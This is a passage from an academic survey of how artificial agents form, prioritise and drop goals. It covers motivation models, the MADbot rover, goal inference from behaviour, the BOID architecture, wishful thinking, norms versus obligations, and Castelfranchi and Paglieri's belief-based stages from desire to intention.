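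New beliefs can also bring a suspended goal back early. For example, when the agent goes to the office to recharge, it is next to the customers' order book. A simple mechanism detects this opportunity and strengthens the goal of checking the book enough to trigger it.

### Choosing goals by their effect on motivations

Luck and d'Inverno (1998), in *Motivated Behaviour for Goal Adoption*, give a more abstract model, which they say can accommodate mechanisms like Norman's. They write a motivation as ⟨*m*, *v*, *b*⟩, where *m* is the kind of motivation, *v* is its strength, and *b* records whether that strength is fixed. Hunger, for example, has a variable strength that rises when the agent goes without food and falls when it eats. An agent may act on a motivation once its strength passes a threshold, or it may follow the strongest one. In their example, greed is a motivation and not a goal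 because it doesn't specify a state of affairs to bring about, but it may lead to the goal of robbing a bank if the agent's other motivations permit.

The agent has a stored collection of goals that it knows about. It scores each set of goals in the collection by how much achieving them would help its motivations, taking its existing goals into account. It then adopts the highest-scoring set *N*:

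new goals = current goals ∪ *N*, where effect(*N*) ≥ effect(*M*) for every set *M* in the collection

The agent drops goals in the same way, choosing the set it would benefit most from losing. This is more permissive than Cohen and Levesque's rule of commitment, because an agent whose motivations shift can give up a goal that it still believes achievable and whose original reason still holds.

Here, an agent generates a goal by retrieving it from the collection. The greedy agent may adopt the goal of robbing a bank for the first time, but only if that goal is already in the collection. With Norman's motives, an agent can form a goal based on what it has just learned, such as which goods are in which room, but the designer still decides what kinds of goals each motive can produce.

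### MADbot: motivations outside or inside the planner

Norman concentrated on deciding when a goal should reach the planner. In *Motivations for MADbot*, Coddington examined how motivations and a planner work together in a robot that explores a simple model of the surface of Mars. Four of the robot's motivations monitor quantities that change as it acts: battery charge, time since it last took a panoramic picture, free data storage, and distance travelled since it last checked its position. Coddington compared two designs, one with these motivations outside the planner and one with them inside.

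In the outside design, the motivations generate goals and pass them to the planner. A science team gives the rover two goals, to photograph two objects, and the planner produces an 11-step plan. After six steps, the rover has gone 116 units of time without taking a panoramic picture. This exceeds the threshold of 100, so the rover acquires the goal of taking one, and the planner revises the rest of the plan to include it. Later, the battery falls to 30 units, below its threshold of 40, and the rover acquires the goal of recharging. It keeps generating goals after it has both photographs, so it can do useful work while out of contact with Earth.

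The planner in this design does not model how much charge each action uses, so it can produce a plan that the battery cannot support. The rover may run out of charge after it acquires the goal of recharging but before it reaches a charging point. The planner often left new goals until the end of the plan, which made this more likely. It also produced wasteful routes, such as driving to a location and straight back.

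In the inside design, Coddington wrote the thresholds into the preconditions of the actions. The rover can drive somewhere only if it will still have enough charge when it arrives, so the planner has to include recharging wherever the route requires it. Coddington tried this on three planners. SGPlan found a plan that kept within all the limits, though it contained redundant actions. Metric-FF reported that it could not find a plan, and LPG-td ran out of time after 30 minutes. Metric-FF and LPG-td could both produce plans quickly when the action descriptions covered only one or two of the motivations. SGPlan also failed when Coddington removed one of the two charging points without increasing the amount of charge the rover could take on.

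The inside design makes recharging an ordinary subgoal, which the planner derives because the rover needs charge to reach somewhere else. This prevents the battery from running flat but leaves the rover unable to start work by itself. If nobody supplies a goal, the rover has no reason to go anywhere and does nothing, like the idle planners Carbonell had complained about.

Coddington proposed a compromise in which the planner would handle battery charge and position, because the rover cannot operate without charge or without knowing where it is. Motivations outside the planner would handle pictures and data storage, where a delay does less harm. Coddington (2007) concluded from experiments with different planners, reported in *Integrating motivations with planning*, that both original designs may provide the desired autonomy but also make the planning problem more complex. The MADbot design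 also includes a component for choosing between competing goals, but Coddington left the method for later work.

### Where do the motivations come from?

Luck and d'Inverno introduced motivations partly to stop a regress. In their framework, anything that serves someone's goal counts as an agent, even a table that supports a computer. The table gets its goal from the computer's owner. But if every agent got its goals from another agent, the chain would never end, so some agents must generate goals from their own motivations. In *Autonomy*, Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe define an autonomous agent by this ability. Such an agent may still need others' help to achieve its goals.

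Explaining goals by motivations raises the question of where the motivations come from. The rover acquires the goal of recharging because it has a motivation to conserve energy, which its designers gave it. Luck and colleagues describe motivations as "non-derivative" and say we can regard them as innate. Norman's agent can cancel a standing arrangement to prepare a customer's regular order if the customer stops paying, but it can never give up maintaining its stock or its battery charge. These researchers take their agents' motivations as given, much as Hobbs and Gordon take the goal of thriving as given.

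A standing motivation and a new belief can still explain why an agent acquired a particular goal at a particular time, and why another agent with the same information did not. The motivation contributes more when the resulting goals go further beyond what the designer wrote down. MADbot's motivations contribute little, because each of the four it monitors has one threshold and one type of goal. The rule "recharge when the battery falls below 40" is hardly different from the designer's single rule for smoke reports. Norman's stock motive is more general because it applies to any goods in any unsuitable room.

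An agent might also acquire new motivations during its life. Carbonell thought people learn some of their social goals by watching more mature members of their group or by being taught directly. Luck and d'Inverno cite the philosopher Aaron Sloman's suggestion that an agent can come to value a subgoal as an end because it has lost the information about why it adopted it. Suppose the hospital robot checks the linen store every night because of a faulty heater, and then loses its record of the heater. It might go on checking the store as an end in itself. In Cohen and Levesque's terms, the goal has lost its reason *Q*, so the robot would drop it only if the goal were achieved or became impossible.

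Both processes can produce a top-level goal that the designer did not supply, but each depends on something the agent already has. Learning from others requires a disposition to learn from them, and Sloman's process requires an earlier goal. Learning agents that earn rewards for setting their own goals similarly depend on a reward that someone chose.

### A program that infers its own goals

In *Software Agents with Concerns of Their Own*, Botelho, Nunes and colleagues (2015) start with a program that follows rules and represents no goals, then give it a way to interpret its own behaviour as goal-directed. They reject the assumption that a goal has to come from an earlier goal or drive.

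Their example is a robot whose instructions make it weld panels to car doors and then attach the doors to cars. A part of the program called the observer records the robot's actions and the state of the world after each one. Once it has recorded several runs of the task, it looks for facts that hold at the end of every run, leaving out any that were true throughout all the runs. With *F* for the set of facts that change and *S*₁ to *S*ₙ for the final states of the *n* runs, the inferred goal is:

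*G* = *F* ∩ *S*₁ ∩ *S*₂ ∩ … ∩ *S*ₙ

This assumes that a successful run ends when the robot has achieved its goal. The welding robot infers that its goal is to have the panels welded and the doors attached. It also learns what each action requires and changes, and that it must weld a panel before attaching the door. It can then judge events by how they affect this goal. A broken welding station is bad, but damage to a car's engine doesn't matter to it. Botelho and colleagues claim only that the robot has information about what is important to it, and leave the question of feelings to future research.

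Inferring a goal changes what the robot does only when another part of the program, the adopter, uses that goal to guide future behaviour. Until then, the robot does not have a goal in the sense of a state it has selected to bring about. Botelho and colleagues built an agent that used a planning algorithm to adopt inferred goals.

The method has trouble telling goals from side effects. Suppose the hospital robot follows a fixed delivery script, and every run ends with the parcel in Ward 6 and the battery less than half full. Both conditions become true during each run and hold at the end, so the observer would treat the low battery as part of the goal. It would make the same mistake with Rao and Georgeff's dental patient, who wants a filling but not the pain that comes with it. More varied runs would help if some ended with a fuller battery, but the observer would still mistake a side effect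 for a goal if it always accompanied success.

The observer also needs the right runs to compare, so Botelho and colleagues group runs that have the same purpose, meaning versions of the same programmed task. Mixing deliveries to Ward 6 with deliveries to Ward 2 would remove both destinations from the inferred goal. The program can therefore discover a purpose only after someone or something has sorted the runs by task.

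Even so, the proposal answers one version of the regress objection. If every goal required an earlier goal or motivation, the chain could never end. Botelho and colleagues show how it can end in a mechanism that only follows rules, and they argue that simple organisms such as bacteria are also such mechanisms. But the proposal doesn't answer the complaint that the agent's goals were given to it. The programmer's instructions largely determine how each run ends, and so which goals the program will find. The designers also supply its disposition to adopt them.

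A hospital robot that inferred its goals from its past deliveries would conclude that its purpose was to deliver parcels. It would then treat the smoke report as important only if the smoke threatened a delivery.

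## The BOID architecture: goals from conflicts between desires, obligations and intentions

Carbonell's catalogue lists both bodily drives and laws as sources of goals, and an agent subject to both cannot always satisfy both. The hospital robot, for example, might have a duty to raise the alarm, a battery that needs charging and a parcel still to deliver. In *The BOID Architecture*, Broersen, Dastani and colleagues (2001) designed an agent that forms its goals by settling such conflicts. BOID stands for beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires, so the design adds obligations to the BDI model. The researchers had in mind an agent overloaded with input, whose main problem is deciding which desires and obligations to follow.

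### How BOID builds a set of goals

In BOID, the agent's beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires are all conditional rules. "If there is smoke, patients are in danger" is a belief rule, and "if patients are in danger, go to the alarm point" is an obligation rule. Intention rules record decisions the agent made earlier.

The program starts with a set of observed facts, which no rule can override, and adds conclusions to it step by step. A rule *a* → *w* applies to a set *E* if the set contains the rule's condition and does not contain the opposite of its conclusion:

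*a* ∈ *E* and ¬*w* ∉ *E*

The program then adds *w*, together with everything that follows logically from the enlarged set, and stops when no rule can add anything new. The finished set, called an extension, contains what the agent believes about its situation and what it aims to do. A planner then looks for suitable actions.

Often several rules apply at once and applying one blocks another, so a priority order determines which is applied first. Broersen and colleagues write each order as a string of letters. An agent of type BODI applies its beliefs first, then its obligations, then its desires, and then its earlier intentions. Of the 24 possible orders, they consider only the six that begin with beliefs, which they call realistic.

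The program goes back to the belief rules after applying any other kind of rule, so that the agent takes in the consequences of one goal before adopting the next. In one example, an agent intends to go to a conference, wants a good hotel and has an obligation not to spend too much. It believes that the secretary has booked an expensive flight. If obligations come before desires, the agent adds "don't spend too much", returns to its beliefs and concludes that the hotel must be cheap, so the desire for a good hotel no longer applies. If desires come first, the agent has already added the good hotel when it gets to its obligations.

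### A social robot and a selfish robot

Suppose the robot in the corridor observes that there is smoke, that its battery is low, that it has a parcel on board, and that it can go to only one place next. It has four rules:

| Kind of rule | Condition | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | smoke | patients in danger |
| Obligation | patients in danger | go to the alarm point |
| Intention | parcel on board | go to Ward 6 |
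| Desire | battery low | go to the charger |

The belief rule applies first and adds "patients in danger". Under the order BODI, the obligation comes next. Its condition is now in the set and nothing contradicts its conclusion, so the robot adds "go to the alarm point". The robot can go to only one place, so this blocks the other two rules, which would send it to the charger and to Ward 6. Under the order BDOI, the desire comes before the obligation, so the robot adds "go to the charger", which blocks the alarm and delivery rules. Both robots have observed the same facts and reached the same beliefs, including that patients are in danger.

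Broersen and colleagues call an agent social if its obligations override its desires, and selfish if its desires override its obligations. But the robot's next destination also depends on where its earlier intentions come in the order:

| Order | What comes straight after beliefs | Where the robot goes |
|---|---|---|
| BOID, BODI | Obligations | Alarm point |
| BDOI, BDIO | Desires | Charger |
| BIOD, BIDO | Intentions | Ward 6 |

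A BIOD robot is social, yet it carries on to Ward 6. Broersen and colleagues accept this result, as they think even a social agent can violate an obligation if it earlier decided to do something else and is not open-minded enough to reconsider. Once the robot has unloaded the parcel, its intention rule stops applying and it goes to the alarm point, whereas a BIDO robot would go and charge its battery. Broersen and colleagues call agents that put intentions first "simple-minded" or "stable".

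The goal of reaching the alarm point comes from a belief and an obligation, without a parent goal. This is more flexible than the single rule "on a smoke report, raise the alarm", because the obligation is about danger, not smoke. A designer who later added belief rules that gas leaks endanger patients would not need to write a new obligation.

Beliefs can also remove goals. If the robot learns that it cannot reach Ward 6, that belief overrides its intention to go there, and the robot retracts the intention and everything it had derived from it. Selected goals that no belief overrides become the robot's earlier intentions in the next round. Broersen and colleagues do not say exactly how the program stores these intentions. If the smoke turns out to be steam, an intention stored as "if patients are in danger, go to the alarm point" would lapse, but one stored without its condition could persist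 after the reason for it had gone. Cohen and Levesque's *Q* was meant to prevent this.

### Choosing between whole sets of goals

A complete priority order always produces one extension. If the designer leaves part of the order unspecified, the program can produce several. For example, if desires come last but obligations and intentions have equal priority, the program builds one extension in which the robot goes to the alarm point and another in which it goes to Ward 6. A separate component then has to choose between them. If the planner cannot find a feasible plan for the chosen extension, this component sends the planner the next best extension.

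Broersen and colleagues explain why an agent should work out everything that follows from each choice before settling a conflict, rather than settling each conflict as soon as it arises. In their example, Al owes one task to Bob and an incompatible task to Chris, and he must tell Bob if he decides not to do Bob's task. Bob's task may be trivial, but failing to warn him would make Al look unreliable. Comparing only the two tasks would miss the duty to warn Bob, because it arises only once Al decides not to do Bob's task.

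The agent has to choose an extension because it has to act. Broersen and colleagues list several ways to choose, such as picking one at random, preferring the one that satisfies the most desires, or preferring the one that overlaps most with the others. They say all of these have drawbacks and leave the question for further research.

### Wishful thinking

All six realistic orders begin with beliefs to prevent wishful thinking. In *The role of goals in belief selection*, Boella, da Costa Pereira and colleagues (2009) define this as choosing beliefs because they are pleasant to imagine, not because evidence supports them. BOID is particularly at risk because it adds beliefs and desires to the same set.

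BOID's ranking of beliefs above desires comes from the philosopher Richmond Thomason. *Desires and Defaults* (Thomason 2010), a revision of a paper from 2000, represents both as default rules, which hold unless something overrides them. Thomason imagines a hiker who believes that it will rain and that rain will make her wet, but who would like to stay dry. If her desire could override her beliefs, she could conclude that she will stay dry in the rain. He also imagines someone away from home who believes that his umbrella is at home and would like to have it with him in an hour. If his wish could override his belief, waiting would count as a good plan for getting the umbrella.

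Broersen and colleagues ran a similar case through their program. The agent wants a holiday, but believes that it cannot get time off work and that it cannot take a holiday without time off. It concludes that there will be no holiday if its beliefs come before its desires, but ends up with a set containing both "holiday" and "no time off" if its desires come first.

Giving beliefs priority over desires is not enough to prevent wishful thinking. Suppose someone wants decaffeinated coffee and believes she can have it only if the café has some, but doesn't know whether it does. Her desire adds "I have decaf" to the set, and her belief rule then adds "decaf is available". No belief contradicts either conclusion, so the priority of beliefs makes no difference. Similarly, a robot that wanted to be in Ward 6 within two minutes, and believed this was possible only if the lift was working, could conclude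 that the lift was working.

Thomason's solution is to require a plan. In his logic BDP, which covers beliefs, desires and planning, the agent first builds a candidate set *E* using both its beliefs and its desires, then adds the steps of a plan *P*. It keeps the result only if it can derive the same set again without using its desires:

*E* must be an extension of ⟨*M* ∪ *P*, *N*<sub>B</sub>⟩

Here *M* contains the beliefs the agent cannot retract and *N*<sub>B</sub> contains its default beliefs. An outcome can come from the agent's desires, but it must follow from its beliefs and the plan. If the coffee drinker believes that the café has decaf, ordering it leads to having it, and the set passes the test. If she has no belief about whether the café has decaf, no plan guarantees the coffee and the set fails.

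In *BOID\**, a revision of BOID, Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts (2022) instead distinguish between rules for reasoning forward from facts and rules for reasoning backward from a purpose. "In order to have decaf, decaf must be available" is a backward rule, so the agent cannot use it to conclude that decaf is available. It only forms the conditional intention to have decaf if there is some, and doesn't act on it until it has reason to believe there is.

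These methods stop a desire from counting as evidence. Boella and colleagues argue that goals can still legitimately influence beliefs when the evidence supports two sets of beliefs equally. Their example is a politician who believes that a liberal policy lowers unemployment, that public spending also lowers it, and that lower unemployment wins elections. A trustworthy adviser then convinces him that a liberal policy will not get him re-elected, so he has to give up either his belief about liberal policy or his belief about elections. If he keeps the belief about elections, he will increase spending, which will get him re-elected if that belief is true. If it is false, he would have lost anyway. Boella and colleagues conclude that he should keep the belief about elections because it lets him pursue a goal he might achieve. They assume that his beliefs do not affect which belief is true.

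The argument is weaker if acting on a false belief has bad consequences. Suppose the politician also prefers not to increase spending, though he cares more about re-election. He should then give up the belief about elections if he follows a rule that guards against the worst outcome, but keep it if he follows one that aims for the best possible outcome. Boella and colleagues call the second rule "wishful thinking".

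### Why choosing goals requires planning

Thomason has another reason for combining goal formation with planning. Suppose someone planning a holiday has definite desires about which places to visit. After working out the costs and schedule, they find that the fares are too high and that they would spend too much of the trip travelling. The reasonable response is to visit fewer places, but a classical planner would treat the original desires as fixed goals.

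Wanting to visit any one of the places may be practical. The traveller discovers the problem only by looking at routes, fares and dates, so choosing the goals first would mean choosing them without the necessary information. BOID can try another set of goals, but only when the planner finds no feasible plan for the first. It would therefore accept a holiday that was possible but far too expensive, unless one of the agent's rules limited its spending.

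A planner with optional goals could weigh the expensive holiday against a shorter one, because the user gives each goal a numerical value. BDP has no such values, so it finds both options open to Thomason's hiker but does not choose between them. She is wet and would like to change into dry clothes, but that means going home, which adds two hours of walking that she would also like to avoid. Thomason thinks that a logic should only make such choices apparent, and that some other method has to compare the discomfort of wet clothes with that of a longer walk.

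BDP also has trouble when the agent lacks information. In another example, the agent wants to stack one toy block on another but knows the position of only one of the three blocks. No plan is certain to work, so the logic returns no extension, not even one in which the agent drops the desire and carries on with something else, as the traveller does.

### From a raw desire to a reasonable goal

In *Towards a formalization of the formation and practicalization of goals*, Wassel and Thomason describe how an agent gets from desires to intentions in three steps. The agent forms provisional goals from its desires and the opportunities it perceives, plans ways to achieve them, then evaluates the plans and commits to the ones worth carrying out. The paper focuses on the first step, which Wassel and Thomason think researchers have neglected.

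They represent a motive as a default rule with a priority. For example, hunger makes eating desirable, but a wish to lose weight may override that. They argue that such rules are more flexible than the thresholds in Coddington's MADbot. A robot that recharges only when its battery falls below 50% has no reason to recharge at 90%, even if it is standing next to a charger with nothing else to do. They propose a rule that makes recharging desirable whenever the battery is less than full, with a priority that rises as the charge falls.

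The main example is a traveller who unpacks in a hotel and finds he has forgotten his toothpaste. He has a standing desire to brush his teeth at bedtime. He also desires toothpaste, because of a general rule that anyone who desires to do something also desires the resources it requires. When he notices that the toothpaste is missing, this desire becomes a provisional goal. He starts to plan, but gets stuck because he does not know where to find a drugstore and has no time to find out. This failure gives him a new desire to know where a drugstore is. Later, he passes one on the way to an appointment. This satisfies the new desire, which revives the abandoned plan, and he goes in and buys toothpaste.

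According to Wassel and Thomason, ordinary subgoal derivation does not explain this, because in the BDI model an agent forms an intention only once it has a complete plan, and the traveller never had one. His desire to find a drugstore came from the plan's failure. It remains linked to the original desire, so he would lose interest in drugstores if the hotel provided toothpaste. Wassel and Thomason admit that their logic does not cover how he notices that the toothpaste is missing and connects this with bedtime, which depends on memory and attention.

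### Obligations and norms

BOID puts promises, regulations and social conventions into a single set of obligations. In *From Desires, Obligations and Norms to Goals*, Dignum, Kinny and Sonenberg separate obligations from norms. An obligation usually results from something the agent did, such as ordering a book, and there is a penalty for not fulfilling it. A norm is more general and lasting, and applies to agents because they belong to a group. In the hospital, the robot might have an obligation to the pharmacist to deliver the parcel, and be subject to a norm that anyone who finds a fire raises the alarm. Calling the robot "social" in BOID's sense would not settle whether delivering the parcel or raising the alarm comes first.

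Dignum and colleagues imagine a software agent that has to buy one copy of a book and has accidentally committed to buying three. It has ordered one from Amazon for $40, won another on eBay for $35, and agreed to buy a third through a broker, El Cheapo, for $28. Its owner can spend only $50. Cancelling the Amazon order would cost $10, so the penalties for breaking its obligations favour paying Amazon. A norm that prioritises public commitments favours eBay. The agent's desire to spend as little as possible favours buying through El Cheapo, which would cost $38 even with the cancellation fee.

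Each source of motivation gives a different ranking of the options, but the agent needs a single ranking. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no general method of combining rankings has every desirable property, such as preserving preferences on which all the sources agree and never letting one source dictate the result. Putting the sources in a fixed order gives up the second of these properties, because the first source decides the result whenever it favors one option over another. In Dignum and colleagues' terms, a dutiful agent puts obligations first and pays Amazon, a social agent puts norms first and pays eBay, and a hedonistic agent puts desires first and pays El Cheapo.

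A single numerical scale would let a strong desire outweigh a minor obligation, but Dignum and colleagues object that the weights would stay the same in every situation, whereas a gain of $10 matters less to someone with a higher income. They suggest a majority rule, under which the agent chooses whatever at least two of the three sources prefer. This rule can't settle the book purchase, because all three sources disagree. New facts resolve the conflict without changing the agent's priorities. The agent persuades Amazon to waive its fee, finds that the eBay seller misdescribed the book, and buys from El Cheapo without breaking any commitment.

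Agents in this model can also give up goals for more reasons than Cohen and Levesque's rule allows. A goal may come to require too many resources or lose its value, as when someone who wants to earn money wins a lottery. The more strongly the designer has made an agent hold to its current goals, the better an alternative must be before the agent switches. In *Argumentation based Resolution of Conflicts Between Desires and Normative Goals*, Modgil and Luck instead propose settling conflicts between desires and norms by weighing arguments for each side. They argue that enforcing norms rigidly can needlessly obstruct an agent's goals, while leaving the decision entirely to the agent can harm the whole system.

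### Who supplies the rules and their priorities?

Pandžić and colleagues criticize BOID for leaving the reasons behind its priorities unstated. Suppose an agent has promised to meet a friend for lunch and sees a drowning child on the way. The original program will help the child if the designer gives that obligation a higher priority than keeping the promise, but it doesn't include a reason for that priority. In their revised version, the agent helps in order to save a life and goes to lunch in order to keep a promise. It compares these purposes and finds that saving a life ranks higher, so it reduces the priority of its intention to meet the friend to zero. It deletes an intention only if it finds that it cannot carry it out. The revised version explains the ranking of the two actions by a ranking of two values, but the designer still has to rank the values.

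Wassel and Thomason face the same difficulty in their example of a computer scientist who is invited to speak at a conference during a family reunion. They give her existing plan to attend the reunion extra priority, then simply assume that her desire for professional advancement outweighs it. They expect such priorities to be hard to keep up to date, because the priorities depend on emotional strength, the value of different outcomes and the risks involved.

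The rules also leave out some reasonable goals. A dieter who wants cheesecake just as much as she wants to keep to her diet might settle for a low-calorie dessert. Wassel and Thomason's logic gives her one extension with the cheesecake and another with the diet, but none with the compromise, because she has no desire for the other dessert. In *The Rationale behind the Concept of Goal*, Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues represent preferences as ordered lists of acceptable outcomes. Such a list could include the low-calorie dessert as second best, but someone would still have to add it.

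Thomason recognizes that a realistic agent would have far too many desires for anyone to enter by hand. Default logic can apply rules but cannot infer new ones, so he thinks an agent that works out its own desires would need a stronger logic. It would also need an account of how people infer desires, though Thomason doubts that they always do, since many desires seem to be felt rather than inferred.

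## Castelfranchi and Paglieri: the beliefs that turn a desire into an intention

In BOID, beliefs can set off or overrule a desire or an obligation. Cristiano Castelfranchi and Fabio Paglieri, of Italy's National Research Council, think that a goal depends on beliefs at many more points on its way to action. In *Reasons*, which he called exploratory, Castelfranchi (1996) began to work out how beliefs determine the course of a goal step by step, from its "firing" until the agent achieves it or gives it up. Paglieri and Castelfranchi (2006) listed the beliefs involved and defined each kind of goal in a talk, *The Role of Beliefs in Goal Dynamics*. In a paper with the same title, Castelfranchi and Paglieri (2007) developed the idea into a model of how a mere desire becomes an intention.

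Castelfranchi and Paglieri define a goal as an anticipatory representation of a state of the world that can govern the agent's behaviour, and whose function is to steer the agent towards that state. The idea comes from cybernetics, the study of self-regulating systems. In *Purposiveness of Human Behavior*, Castelfranchi (2022) recalls a classic example in which someone hammering a nail compares a mental image of the nail driven into the wall with the nail they see.

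Castelfranchi and Paglieri use "goal" more broadly than most of the work described so far, because a representation only needs the potential to govern behaviour to count as one. The term covers desires the agent has not selected, and even wishes nobody can pursue, such as a wish for a sunny day. A desire and an intention are therefore goals at different stages of one process.

Paglieri and Castelfranchi add the postulate that a cognitive agent cannot activate, keep, prefer, plan for or pursue a goal without relevant beliefs to support it, though these may be implicit. BDI models already include some of these beliefs. Their agents choose actions they believe will work, and under Cohen and Levesque's rule they may drop a goal they believe achieved or impossible. Paglieri and Castelfranchi consider this list far too short.

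### One desire in four stages

Their model has four stages. At each one, the goal needs certain beliefs to be present, others to be absent, or both:

| Stage | Beliefs that support the goal | Beliefs that can stop it | Type of goal that results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | Motivating: triggering or conditional | None | Active (a desire) |
| Evaluation | None | Assessment: already satisfied, self-realizing or impossible | Pursuable |
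| Deliberation | Preference: value and urgency | Cost; incompatibility | Chosen |
| Checking | Means-end | Precondition: incompetence or lack of conditions | Executive |

A triggering belief activates a goal through an association the agent already has. A robot that associates smoke with protecting patients acquires the goal of making the patients near the linen store safe as soon as it believes there is smoke. A conditional belief activates a goal that has a condition built into it. A robot with the goal "if patients are in danger, make them safe" must first conclude that they are in danger, as in BOID's obligation rule.

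At the evaluation stage, three beliefs could stop the goal. The robot might believe that the patients have already left, that the sprinklers will put out the fire without its help, or that nothing can save the patients. If it believes none of these, the goal becomes pursuable. It doesn't have to believe that success is possible. Not knowing its chances therefore doesn't stop the robot at this stage, whereas not knowing about the smoke would have kept it from activating the goal at the first stage.

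Cohen and Levesque's rule does not let an agent drop a goal merely because it expects the goal to come about anyway. Paglieri and Castelfranchi's model adds a role for that expectation. Because of its belief about the sprinklers, the robot has no reason to act, though it still wants the patients to be safe. Castelfranchi calls such goals passive. Some leave the agent nothing to do but hope, and others require only that it not interfere.

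At the deliberation stage, the robot considers what it would have to give up to pursue the goal and whether the goal conflicts with others. Paglieri and Castelfranchi distinguish three kinds of incompatibility. Two goals may contradict each other, like a ringing alarm and a silent ward. They may compete for the same resources, as the alarm and the parcel compete for the robot's time. Or one may be unnecessary because both serve the same end, as when either ringing the bell or calling the switchboard would be enough. Beliefs about value and urgency then determine which goal takes precedence. The robot might believe that the patients' lives matter more than the parcel, and that it will soon be too late to warn them.

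At the checking stage, the robot must believe that some action would achieve the goal, such as ringing the alarm to get people out. It must not believe that it lacks the skill to press the button, or that outside conditions prevent it from doing so.

The definitions build on one another. With GOAL(*p*) for an active goal that *p*:

P-GOAL(*p*) = GOAL(*p*) ∧ no assessment belief against *p*

C-GOAL(*p*) = P-GOAL(*p*) ∧ no prohibitive cost belief ∧ (no incompatibility belief about *p* ∨ no goal *r* preferred to *p*)

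E-GOAL(*p*) = C-GOAL(*p*) ∧ no precondition belief against *p*

P, C and E stand for pursuable, chosen and executive. The second definition, read literally, works badly when two goals tie. If the robot considers the alarm and the parcel equally valuable and equally urgent, it prefers neither, so both become chosen goals even though it can pursue only one. In Castelfranchi's 2022 account, an agent's intentions must be consistent with one another. This requirement would rule out that result but would not determine which goal the robot should choose.

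### Why a chosen goal is not yet an intention

An intention also needs an action. Paglieri and Castelfranchi describe it as a combination of a target, which is what the agent wants to achieve, and a vehicle, which is the action or plan that will achieve it. They distinguish a future-directed intention (FDI), which the agent has settled on for later, from a present-directed intention (PDI), which it is ready to carry out now. For a target *p* and an action *A*:

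FDI(*p*) if and only if C-GOAL(*p*) ∧ C-GOAL(*A*) ∧ Bel(*A* is a means to *p*)

PDI(*p*) if and only if C-GOAL(*p*) ∧ E-GOAL(*A*) ∧ Bel(*A* is a means to *p*)

The formulas differ only in the status of the action. Suppose the robot has decided to make the patients safe by ringing the alarm, but is still in the corridor. It believes it cannot ring the alarm from there, so the action is a chosen goal and the intention is future-directed. When it reaches the alarm point, it no longer has that belief, so the action becomes an executive goal and the intention present-directed. Castelfranchi's own example of a future-directed intention is someone who decides in February to spend Easter on Capri. The intention is already "in agenda" and limits what else the person can plan, though there is nothing to do about it yet.

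Wassel and Thomason objected that a BDI agent forms an intention only once it has a complete plan. In Castelfranchi and Paglieri's model, an agent can intend to do something without having specified what it will do. In Castelfranchi's later version, the agent has to believe that it knows how to achieve the goal or will find out how.

Castelfranchi (2014), in *Intentions in the Light of Goals*, points out that an intention with two layers can fail in two ways. The robot might be unable to ring the alarm, or it might ring it without getting anyone to leave. He also argues that an intention need not come from a desire. In the 2022 account, desires are goals that arise within the agent and are usually pleasant, whereas duties come from outside. The robot's duty to raise the alarm can therefore pass through the same stages as a desire, even though the 2006 talk equated active goals with desires.

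### What happens when a belief changes

If each stage depends on certain beliefs, changing those beliefs should undo the stage. Morveli-Espinoza, Possebom and colleagues (2019) developed this idea in a formal version of the model, presented in *Argumentation-based intention formation process*. In their system, an argument consists of a conclusion and the beliefs and rules that support it. At each stage, the agent builds arguments, identifies which ones contradict others, and uses the ones it accepts to decide whether a goal advances to the next stage.

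Their example is a rescue robot that finds a man with a broken arm after a natural disaster. Under one rule, anyone with a broken bone is severely injured. Under a second, people with a broken arm are not, and under a third, people with an open fracture are. The man has an open fracture, so two arguments support "severely injured" and one opposes it. The robot therefore accepts that he is severely injured and activates the goal of taking him to hospital. It also activates the goal of answering a call for help from another zone.

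The robot can take people who weigh up to 80 kg. The man weighs 70 kg and a bed has become available, so the hospital goal is pursuable. The hospital trip needs 65 units of energy and the other call needs 30, but the robot has only 85, so it cannot do both. It chooses the hospital trip, which has an importance of 0.9 against 0.7 for the call. It has a plan for the trip and the plan's conditions hold, so the goal becomes executive.

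Morveli-Espinoza and colleagues also specify what happens if new information undermines any of these steps before the robot carries out the goal. Applied to the smoke in the corridor, their rules give these results:

| New information | Effect on the supporting beliefs | What happens to the goal |
|---|---|---|
| The smoke is steam from the laundry | The goal loses its motivating belief | Cancelled |
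| A collapsed ceiling has cut the patients off | The robot believes it cannot make them safe | Returns to active |
| A patient in Ward 6 will die without the drug in the parcel | The robot no longer considers this goal the most valuable | Returns to pursuable |
| The alarm button is behind a locked door | The conditions for the plan no longer hold | Returns to chosen |

A goal can be cancelled at any stage. Even if the robot is about to press the button, learning that the smoke is steam removes the goal, because every later status depends on the first. The motivating belief plays the same role as the reason *Q* in Cohen and Levesque's rule.

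Impossibility has a weaker effect in the model than under that rule, because the robot keeps the goal as a desire. If rescuers clear a way through, the goal can again advance toward becoming an intention without a new smoke report. A locked door has even less effect, because the robot remains committed to helping the patients and only has to wait or find another way to warn them.

In one case, the agent cancels a goal regardless of its beliefs about that goal. The programmer sets a maximum number of reasoning cycles that a goal can spend at one stage, and the agent cancels any goal that reaches it. Morveli-Espinoza and colleagues justify this limit by noting that a chosen goal may tie up resources that other goals could use. The limit is sensible engineering, but it is hard to reconcile with their claim that beliefs fully support every change in a goal's status.

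The agent records each change in a goal's status and the arguments behind it, so someone can later ask the rescue robot why it took the man to hospital rather than a shelter. An ordinary BDI agent could report only that a desire became an intention. *Goal Reasoning and Explanations Generation in BDI-extended Agents*, by Morveli-Espinoza, Nieves and colleagues, describes a simulator that answers such questions in plain English.

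These explanations can also reveal poor reasoning. In a version of the example from Morveli-Espinoza, Possebom and Tacla's *Argumentation-Based Agents that Explain Their Decisions* (2020), the robot has conflicting information about whether the hospital has a free bed, with equally strong arguments on each side. It accepts that there is a bed because the opposite belief would block its goal, which looks like wishful thinking. The robot skips the comparison of outcomes that Boella and colleagues require before an agent may use a goal to break such a tie. If there is no bed, it wastes a journey when it could have answered the other call.

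### Is an intention a distinct state of mind?

Bratman, the philosopher who inspired the BDI model, called intentions "distinctive states of mind, on a par with beliefs and desires". His best argument is that intentions have effects that even the strongest desires cannot have. An intention controls what someone does, while a desire may only influence it. A robot could want the patients to be safe more than anything else and still not have decided to do anything about it. An intention also has inertia, meaning that the person tends to keep it without reconsidering. Finally, it shapes further reasoning, because the person looks for ways to carry it out and rules out options that conflict with it.

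Paglieri and Castelfranchi agree that intentions exist and have these properties, but deny that intentions are basic. They compare intentions to molecules made of goals and beliefs, whereas Bratman, they say, treats them as mental atoms. Their best argument is that this view explains how an intention comes about as well as what it is. It also shows what desires and intentions have in common, and would let a formal theory use fewer basic notions.

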